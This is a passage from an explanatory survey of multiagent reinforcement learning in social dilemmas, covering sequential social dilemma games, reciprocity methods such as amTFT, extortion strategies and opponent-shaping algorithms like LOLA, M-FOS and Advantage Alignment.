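Peter Stone, a computer scientist who worked on robot soccer, replied in the same year that game theory is not a useful way to describe many multiagent problems. In a complex task, the agents may be unable to list their strategies, let alone compute an equilibrium. *Multiagent Learning Paradigms* credits Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown with the more basic point that learning requires some regularity to persist over time, so that past experience helps to predict the future. A fixed tit-for-tat player provides this regularity, but a co-player that is still learning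 provides it only to an agent that can predict how the co-player will change.

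## Deep reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, from 2017

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing the move labelled C, but a fishing fleet limits its catch through weeks of steering, waiting and hauling. An observer has to judge from the whole pattern of actions whether the fleet is cooperating. By 2017, researchers could train agents on problems like the fleet's with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network turns raw observations, such as the pixels of a game screen, into actions.

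Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that modelling cooperation as a series of actions instead of a single choice matters for theory as well as realism. Cooperation over many steps comes in degrees, and each player sees part of what the other is starting to do before committing itself. Agents also have to learn how to cooperate while learning whether to, and either cooperation or defection may be much harder to learn than the other.

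### Defining a sequential social dilemma

The definition starts from the four payoffs of a two-player matrix game: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for the lone cooperator and T for the lone defector. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma if

- R > P and R > S;
- 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation;
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

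In the prisoner's dilemma, players have both motives to defect, fear and greed. In the stag hunt they have only fear, and in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, they have only greed. Social dilemmas are a broader class than the prisoner's dilemma, because in the other two games defection is the better choice only against some co-players.

To apply these conditions to a game with many steps, the experimenter picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Trained policies that score below a lower threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. The experimenter then draws one policy for each player, runs a full episode, and records the players' total rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. Repeating this until the averages settle gives the empirical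 payoff matrix. A Markov game with its two sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, this matrix meets the conditions above. Whether a game is a dilemma therefore depends partly on which policies training happened to produce and where the experimenter set the thresholds.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents on a grid collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

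Each agent was a naive learner with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of Q-values. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less often otherwise.

For the payoff matrix, policies from the most peaceful settings served as cooperators and policies from the most aggressive settings as defectors. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take everything. The fear arises because a peaceful agent gets no time alone against an aggressive one, while two aggressive agents each get some by repeatedly removing each other.

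In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, with a bonus if both wolves are within that radius. Increasing this bonus or the radius led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or Chicken.

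A third experiment kept the games and changed the learners.

| Change to both agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more defection | more defection |
| Larger store of past experience to train on | less defection | less defection |
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |

The effect of network size depends on which skill is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it must track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone without attending to its partner, but hunting together takes coordination. A larger network helps agents learn the harder skill, so it makes them more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, adds that the more capable agents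 in Gathering tagged more at every level of scarcity. The explanation fits the results well, though it rests on two games and two network sizes. A payoff matrix could not have predicted the difference, since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents with a higher discount factor, meaning more patient ones, defected more in Gathering because the gain from defecting comes later. An agent first spends time aiming and then collects the extra apples. This seems to contradict the theory of repeated games, where patience supports cooperation because punishment comes later. But agents in Gathering could not punish past attacks, since their policies chose each action from the current picture alone and kept no memory of who had attacked whom. Peaceful agents were therefore not reciprocating, but were in settings where tagging brought no net benefit. When apples grew back faster than one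 agent could eat them, even patient agents did not learn to tag.

### Harvesting from a commons

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides sequential social dilemmas into two kinds. In a public goods dilemma, individuals make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone can use. In a commons dilemma, they use up something that everyone shares. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues introduced the standard commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017).

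Twelve separate deep Q-learners harvest apples on one map. The chance that an empty spot regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.1 per step with more than four, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. A patch that the agents strip completely stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can again fire a beam, and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

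Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of the state of the group, because an agent's own score indicates little about it. Let Rᵢ be agent i's total reward in an episode of H steps with N agents.

- **Efficiency** is the group's reward per step, Σᵢ Rᵢ / H.
- **Equality** is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), or one minus the Gini coefficient. It equals 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/12 if one of twelve takes everything.
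- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and steady harvesting that strips the map by the halfway point gives about 250.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, N minus the average number in time-out.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents together went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they wandered, collected the apples they came across and stopped using the beam, which brought no benefit while apples were plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting, and the stock collapsed. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they began to tag one another with the beam, at first when apples were scarce and later also when they were plentiful. Peace fell,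 while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

Tagged agents cannot eat, so constant fighting, rather than restraint, kept the number of harvesters low enough for the apples to grow back. With the tagging beam disabled, the trained agents harvested much less sustainably. Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to reach sustainable use of a commons, but their evidence supports this only where agents can exclude each other from the resource.

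Further experiments tested the effect of exclusion directly. When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it took over a small territory, kept a healthy stock of apples there and earned more than the others, who exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents could tag, walled regions with a single entrance made the outcome more unequal, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep the apples there for itself. This lead faded as others learned if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one region was richer.

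Perolat and colleagues also estimated what an agent would earn by tagging or not tagging, given how many others did each. Late in training, tagging was better whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag, but the group did best when seven players refrained. The agents had therefore escaped the worst outcome but still faced a social dilemma. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) addresses such problems by training a planner that divides the resources grown in each local pool but does not control the players' actions.

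### Tit-for-tat for games with many steps

These experiments show where naive learners end up. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead set out to design one good agent in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018, first released in 2017). The agent can practise the game beforehand, then meets an unknown co-player once. Like tit-for-tat, it should cooperate first, respond to exploitation, forgive, and be easy to understand. They call their method approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

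1. **Train two kinds of policy by self-play.** In selfish training, each of two agents receives its own reward. In cooperative training, each receives the sum of both rewards. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this reverses the slope that leads a naive learner to defect.
2. **Measure what the co-player gains by deviating.** When the co-player's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates the game many times from each of the two actions, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the co-player's average reward is its debit for that step.
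3. **Keep a running total.** While the total debit is below a threshold, the agent follows the cooperative policy.
4. **Punish for long enough to cancel the gain.** Once the total passes the threshold, the agent uses further simulations to find a number of steps k for which switching to the selfish policy costs the co-player more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1. It plays selfishly for k steps, clears the debit and cooperates again.

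In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the co-player gains 2 from a single defection and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. With α = 1.5, the punishment must reduce the co-player's discounted payoff by more than 3. One round reduces it by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and two rounds by 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, so the agent defects twice. Unlike tit-for-tat, it then returns to cooperation whatever the co-player did in the meantime.

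Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT on two games. In Coins, two players on a five-by-five grid get 1 point for taking any coin, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In a version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the best joint result is an endless rally. They compared amTFT with the two trained policies and with a form of grim trigger that defects forever after any departure from its own cooperative policy. These are the results for Coins.

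| Strategy | Score against its own kind | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Safety is a strategy's score against a selfish player, minus the score a selfish player would get against the same opponent. The incentive is how much more a co-player scores against the strategy by always cooperating than by always being selfish, and it is positive only for amTFT. The pattern was the same in Pong, where the incentive was 2.5 for amTFT and negative for the other strategies. Grim trigger failed because a co-player can cooperate in many ways. When two routes to the same coin are equally good, grim trigger treats the unexpected one as defection, while amTFT assigns it a debit of zero.

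Ordinary self-play may not find such a strategy by itself. In both games, selfish self-play produced agents that grabbed every coin or tried to win every point, but those agents had no memory and so could not have reciprocated. Lerer and Peysakhovich give stronger evidence from the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, where learning can be drawn more strongly to permanent defection than to the cooperative equilibria. This agrees with what Sandholm and Crites found for pairs of Q-learners.

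A selfish learner can learn to cooperate if its co-player already reciprocates. In Coins, new learners trained against a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish agents playing each other. Learners trained against the purely cooperative policy learned to exploit it. The test did not work in Pong, where training was unstable under the settings the test needed.

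### Judging a co-player by results

amTFT has to see the co-player's actions and run many simulations during play. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a cheaper rule for games where actions are hidden. The agent looks only at its own average reward. It cooperates while this average is above

(1 − α) ρ_CC + α ρ_CD,

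where ρ_CC is its average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α, now between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. Otherwise it plays the selfish policy.

They proved that, in the long run, a cooperative co-player gets the full reward of mutual cooperation, while one that keeps the agent's reward below the threshold gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run average rewards do not depend on where the game starts. A co-player that has defected can get the agent to cooperate again sooner by giving it extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

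Their main test was Fishery, a game in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish mature as they swim across, and a young fish is worth 1 while a mature fish is worth 3, so agents cooperate by leaving young fish for the other agent to catch when mature. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

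However, averages respond slowly. With α = 0.05 and the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a co-player must defect 6 times to bring the average below the threshold, and after 1,000 rounds it must defect 53 times.

Results are worse when losses depend on chance. In a risky version of Pong, a player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2. The table gives safety and incentive scores for both methods in games of fixed length.

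| | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive | Risky Pong: safety | Risky Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based rule | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

An opponent that has scored five times has a 59% chance of having done no damage yet, and until damage occurs, an agent that watches only its own reward cannot tell that it is facing a defector. Such an agent can also mistake bad luck for defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, in which one person divides money by choosing between a die that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an unfair split. If the fair die happens to give an unfair split, the outcome-based rule treats the person who chose it as a defector, whereas amTFT would look at which die the person chose. People in the experiment also relied heavily on the outcome.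 Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents need to consider both outcomes and expected consequences, since outcomes can mislead and expected consequences can be impossible to calculate when actions are hidden.

### Agreeing on what counts as cooperation

Both methods define cooperation as maximising the sum of rewards, and both assume that one player's cooperative policy works with any cooperative policy the other might have. This is reasonable in symmetric games like Coins, but it can fail in games where two players gain only if they choose the same option, because their cooperative policies may choose different ones.

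| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players get the largest total, 5, if both choose A, but the worse-off player gets the most, 2, if both choose B. If one agent were designed to maximize the total and the other to maximize the worse-off player's payoff, both would get 0 even though both were designed to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge this problem and leave the choice of objective to the designer.

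In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché made that choice an explicit part of the agent. Their learning tit-for-tat takes a welfare function, which scores how good an outcome is for everyone together, for example by the sum of the rewards or by the smallest reward. The agent learns a policy that maximises this function, and it punishes a co-player that is not learning to do the same.

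Both agents keep learning during play, so an odd move may be exploration rather than defection. The agent therefore fits two models to the co-player's recent actions. One represents a cooperative learner with an unknown amount of randomness, and the other can represent any behaviour. The agent resamples the data many times and punishes the co-player if the flexible model fits better in a large enough share of the resamples, about 95% at the strictest threshold tested. Punishment lasts one episode of 20 steps, during which the agent follows a policy trained to minimise the co-player's reward.

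In the iterated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, two such agents learned to cooperate. An agent also learned to cooperate when paired with an exploiter that knew the test and defected whenever it expected to escape detection. But over only 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, some exploitation benefited the exploiter. Clifton and Riché treated the choice of algorithm as a game between the agents' owners, and in equilibrium one owner used an exploiter 12% of the time.

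This answers the objection only if the owners agree on a welfare function beforehand, and all the experiments used the sum of rewards. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens without such agreement. They trained amTFT agents independently, giving each either the sum of rewards or a welfare function that also penalises inequality. The agents still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. In the game above and an asymmetric version of Coins, cooperation fell sharply when the agents' welfare functions differed. In asymmetric Coins, agents even punished co-players for following the other welfare function.

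Their remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions. If the co-player seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But this flexibility can be exploited. Suppose each owner in the game above either accepts both principles or insists on the one that favours its agent. The average payoffs, excluding the rounds before the agents match, are as follows:

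| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each owner does best by insisting if the other is flexible, but if both insist, they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability as a basic limit of the approach.

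Clifton and Riché assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, which they call perhaps their most restrictive assumption. Without it, an owner can gain by misreporting payoffs even if the agents share a welfare function. For example, the owners might agree to maximise the sum of payoffs but have to report their own. If player 2's owner claims that player 2 gets 4 when both choose B, the reported total for B becomes 6, the agents choose B, and player 2 gets 2 instead of 1.

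## Agents that anticipate each other's learning, from 2017

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents punish and forgive by rules that their designers wrote. Another way to get reciprocity is to build agents that expect their co-players to learn, unlike naive learners, which wrongly treat them as fixed. Such an agent can choose its behaviour partly to influence what its co-player learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and use "opponent" for any co-player, even one with largely shared interests. Shaping can lead two learners to reciprocate, but it can also let one exploit the other, and researchers developed the exploitative use first.

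### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who remembers only the last round can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the co-player does. In one of their examples, the player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection.

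Against a co-player that always cooperates, this player cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. It earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, about 3.73 a round, while the co-player earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. Mutual defection would give each of them 1, so the player's surplus over mutual defection is 30/11, three times the co-player's 10/11.

The ratio holds against every co-player because, in a long game, a player's rate of cooperation is the same whether one counts from this round or the next. So if we take the player's chance of cooperating next round and subtract 1 if it cooperated this round, or 0 if it did not, the difference must average zero. The extortioner makes this difference proportional to its own surplus minus three times the co-player's surplus. That quantity must therefore average zero too. Here is the calculation, with the extortioner's move first.

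| Last round | Own surplus | Co-player's surplus | Own − 3 × co-player's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any number from 13 up would work as the divisor in place of 26. The same recipe with a factor of 1 instead of 3, and a divisor of 5, gives tit-for-tat, which is therefore the fair member of the family.

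Since the two surpluses rise and fall together, a co-player that raises its own payoff raises the extortioner's three times as fast. Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that made small changes to its strategy that raised its own payoff, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run the co-player ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 a round while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory does not help the co-player, because for any strategy that uses it, there is a strategy that remembers only the previous round and gets the same result.

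Two extortioners playing each other end up both defecting and earn 1 each, so extortion loses its advantage as it spreads. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) considers extortioners that can recognise each other and concludes that their advantage would also be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

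### The co-player's next step

An extortioner keeps a fixed strategy and waits for the co-player to adapt. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) built the co-player's adaptation into the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, adjusts the agent's strategy based on how well the agent will do after the co-player's next update, instead of how well it does now.

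Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ the players' expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. If the co-player is a naive learner with step size η, its next step is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂.

For a small step, the agent's return afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.

The agent now differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. The first part gives the ordinary policy gradient. The second part gives something new, because the co-player's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. With a step size δ of its own, the agent's update is

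θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ].

In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much a change in the agent's policy alters the co-player's next learning step. Their product pushes the agent towards policy changes that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that benefits the agent. Foerster and colleagues left out another term, which arises because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁.

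In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the extra term pushes player 1 further toward defection. Player 1's payoff rises with p₂, the co-player's probability of cooperating, at the rate 4 − p₁. The co-player's own payoff changes with p₂ at the rate −(1 + p₁), which falls by 1 for each unit of p₁. The extra term is therefore −η(4 − p₁), which is always negative. The more player 1 cooperates, the faster the co-player learns to defect, so player 1 can slow that learning only by cooperating less.

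Repetition gives the agent something better to teach. Suppose it cooperates with probability p after the co-player cooperates and with probability q after the co-player defects, and suppose the co-player simply cooperates at a constant rate y. In the long run the agent cooperates at the rate x = q + (p − q)y, and the co-player's slope in y is

−(1 + x) + (p − q)(4 − y).

The first part is the usual temptation to defect, and the second is the reward for cooperating, which depends on how strongly the agent responds. At x = y = 1/2 the slope is −1.5 + 3.5(p − q), so the co-player learns to cooperate once p − q exceeds 3/7.

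A naive learner that starts out unresponsive never learns to reciprocate. At p = q = y = 1/2, its slopes in p and q are both −0.75, so the two probabilities fall together and stay equal. The extra term adds 10.5η to the slope in p and −14η to the slope in q. With η = 0.1, the slopes become +0.30 and −2.15, so the agent learns to reward cooperation and punish defection at the same time, which two untrained learners could not do.

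### How well LOLA worked

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96 and payoffs of 0 for a lone defector, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for a lone cooperator. Each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They did 50 training runs, first with exact gradients and then with gradients estimated from sampled games.

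| Two learners of the same kind | Consistent with tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

LOLA played in a round-robin tournament against older learning algorithms, including a naive Q-learner. It had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

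The Coin Game was a harder test, since the policies were recurrent neural networks and the agents could only estimate their gradients. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. Two LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. When each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves, the rate fell to about 60%.

### Riders on a tandem

LOLA can also push agents away from a good outcome that they have already reached. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and pedal with forces x and y. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

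L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Each rider likes to pedal forwards, but both suffer if the forces do not balance. Ordinary gradient descent can stop at any point on the line x + y = 1, where the losses average 0. A LOLA rider pedals harder because it expects the other to ease off in response, but both riders do this, so neither eases off. At a learning rate of 0.1 they settle at x + y = 4/3, where the losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

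An older method, which they name LookAhead, predicts the co-player's next step but ignores the agent's influence on it. LookAhead stays on the line, but in the prisoner's dilemma it mostly defects. Their own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), follows LookAhead and adds LOLA's shaping term with a weight between 0 and 1. Two rules set the weight at each update:

- if the shaping term pulls against LookAhead's direction, SOS reduces the weight until the combined step still points broadly LookAhead's way;
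- when the ordinary gradients become small, the weight shrinks with their square, so shaping fades out near a resting point.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable resting point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. In 300 runs of each game, SOS matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and reached an average loss of 0 in the tandem game. The convergence guarantee does not ensure cooperation, since LookAhead has it too.

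### Two shapers that expect each other

A likely cause of the arrogance was LOLA's assumption that its co-player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. One could build a second-order agent that models its co-player as a LOLA agent, then a third-order agent that models its co-player as second-order, and so on, but this sequence need not converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, starting from x = y = 0, successive orders predict steps of 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, increasing without limit.

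Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, looked directly for the point where such a sequence should end. If f₁ and f₂ are the players' updates and α is the learning rate, consistent players satisfy

f₁ = −α ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each player's update is then the right response to the update the other will actually make. COLA trains two neural networks to satisfy both equations as closely as possible, then uses the networks to update the policies.

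Willi and colleagues proved that consistent players can still leave the line of good outcomes in the tandem game, so consistency does not eliminate arrogance. At a learning rate of 0.1, two identical linear updates that satisfy the equations settle at x + y ≈ 1.17, with an average loss of 0.2, less than half of LOLA's. The riders still push too hard, because each has a reason to pressure the other even when its forecast is correct.

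COLA did help in other games when players assumed large learning steps. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes to split 10 dollars either evenly or 8 to 2, and both get nothing if the other refuses. COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the even split. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat, and the total payoff was close to the maximum. When players assumed small steps, every method ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and in the 8-to-2 split in the ultimatum game.

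### Shaping as a game of its own

All these methods look only a step or so ahead and need derivatives of the co-player's learning rule. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both limits by treating the shaping problem as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem on a slower clock. In their method, M-FOS, one step of a higher-level game is an entire episode of the original game:

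1. The shaper observes the policies that both players used in the last episode.
2. It chooses its own policy for the next episode.
3. The players play the episode, and the shaper's reward is its total payoff.
4. The co-player updates its policy in whatever way it normally does.

The shaper learns to maximise its reward over 100 such steps. It does not need to know the co-player's learning rule, because it observes the rule's effects from one episode to the next. It can also accept an early loss to teach the co-player something useful later. When a game's policies are too large to use as inputs, M-FOS uses the recent history of play instead.

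Trained against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned to extort them without guidance from its designers. It averaged −0.51 a round and the naive learner averaged −2.14, whereas mutual cooperation gives each player −1. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which treats M-FOS as a security case study, describes how, once the learner cooperates consistently, M-FOS alternates between extortion and plain defection, and the learner's behaviour swings back and forth in response.

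Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against each other. They started each agent against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. This schedule avoids the endless regress, since each agent learns from experience with the other. The pairs settled on mutual cooperation through something like tit-for-tat, and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that shapers trained against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while shapers trained together learn to reciprocate.

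### Shaping through the co-player's values

M-FOS needs many episodes of the co-player's learning to gain one piece of experience, so training it takes a lot of computation. *LOQA* (2024) reduces the computation by assuming that the co-player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂), where Q₂ is the action's long-run value to the co-player. That value depends on how the agent will behave later, so the agent can make an action more attractive to the co-player by rewarding it afterwards. This requires no simulated learning steps. After 7,000 training iterations in the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA's policy resembled tit-for-tat.

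Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats what the player could expect in that state. Write A₁ₜ and A₂ₜ for the agent's and the co-player's advantages at step t. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ₜ in the policy gradient with

A*ₜ = A₁ₜ + βγ ( Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁ₖ ) A₂ₜ,

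where the sum runs over all earlier steps k.

- **A₁ₜ** is the usual term, the agent's own gain from what has just happened.
- **The sum** records how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most. It is positive if the interaction has been better than expected.
- **A₂ₜ** is the co-player's gain at this step.
- **β** sets the strength of shaping, and **γ** is the discount factor.

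If the past has been good for the agent, the extra term reinforces actions that help the co-player and discourages actions that hurt it. If the past has been bad, it does the opposite. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and cooperating now gives the agent 1 less than expected and the co-player 3 more. If the previous step brought the agent an advantage of 2, then A* = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 3.86, and cooperation becomes more likely. If the previous step brought −2, then A* = −5.86, and cooperation becomes less likely. The formula produces reciprocity without an explicit rule for cooperation or defection.

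Duque and colleagues showed that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form to their own method's under certain assumptions about the policies, and that LOQA's differs only by a scaling factor. They also proved that their term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from one. Since mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, as is tit-for-tat, the method relies on agents not reaching mutual defection first as they learn.

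In the prisoner's dilemma, small recurrent networks trained with the method consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat across ten runs. In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator, and an unconditional defector could not exploit them. The method extends to more players by adding one such term for each of them. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used that version in a simulated economy of five companies and three investors under climate risk, where agents trained with it produced more total wealth than standard learners. They first had to make spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulator, because at the default setting the game was hardly a social dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with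 Large Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to language models.

### What a shaper has to know

One criticism of LOLA is that it relies on the other agent's policy parameters, which competitors seldom publish. Later methods need less information about the other agent, but most still need some that a real co-player might hide.

| Method | What it uses about the co-player while learning |
|---|---|
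| LOLA | Policy parameters, payoffs, an assumed learning rule |
| LOLA with an inferred policy | Observed moves, payoffs, an assumed learning rule |
| M-FOS, matrix games | The policy |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | Rewards |
| LOQA and Advantage Alignment | Estimates of the co-player's values, learned from its rewards |

This would have given Advantage Alignment an unfair edge over ordinary learners in a bargaining game, so Duque and colleagues made both sides' private valuations public when they compared the two.

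Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, offer the strongest reply so far. Once deployed, their system, DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. After each match of 20 rounds, a trained network takes this record and outputs a change to the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches, rather than designing the update rule by hand. At first, 40% of the lifetimes were against copies of the agent, 40% against naive learners and the rest against nearly constant cooperators and defectors. Training relied on exact payoffs and known kinds of co-player, so the method still needs this extra information, but only before deployment.

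In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS got a naive learner to cooperate 92.9% of the time while cooperating only 16.4% of the time itself. To test whether this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, and the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time, not on the final policy alone. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation in the final rounds. It also ranked first on average over five games in a tournament that included M-FOS. But in the Coin Game, the only one of the five with movement on a grid, the learned rule was an ordinary policy gradient with no shaping. Without privileged information, DUOS has so far shaped co-players only in small games.

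Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results before admitting it to the tournament, but they could not reproduce those of LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which are less computationally intensive. This suggests that these two methods are sensitive to implementation details, though one failed attempt does not refute either method's published results.

### The same policy in different parameters

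The direction of a LOLA update also depends on how programmers represent the policy. In the example above, the slope in p with η = 0.1 was +0.30, so the agent learned to reward cooperation. Suppose instead that both players store their probabilities as log-odds, as neural networks usually do. At a probability of 1/2, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much. This factor enters the shaping term twice for the co-player, so the term shrinks from 1.05 to about 0.07 and the total becomes −0.68. The agent now learns to reward cooperation less, although the game, the behaviour and η are the same.

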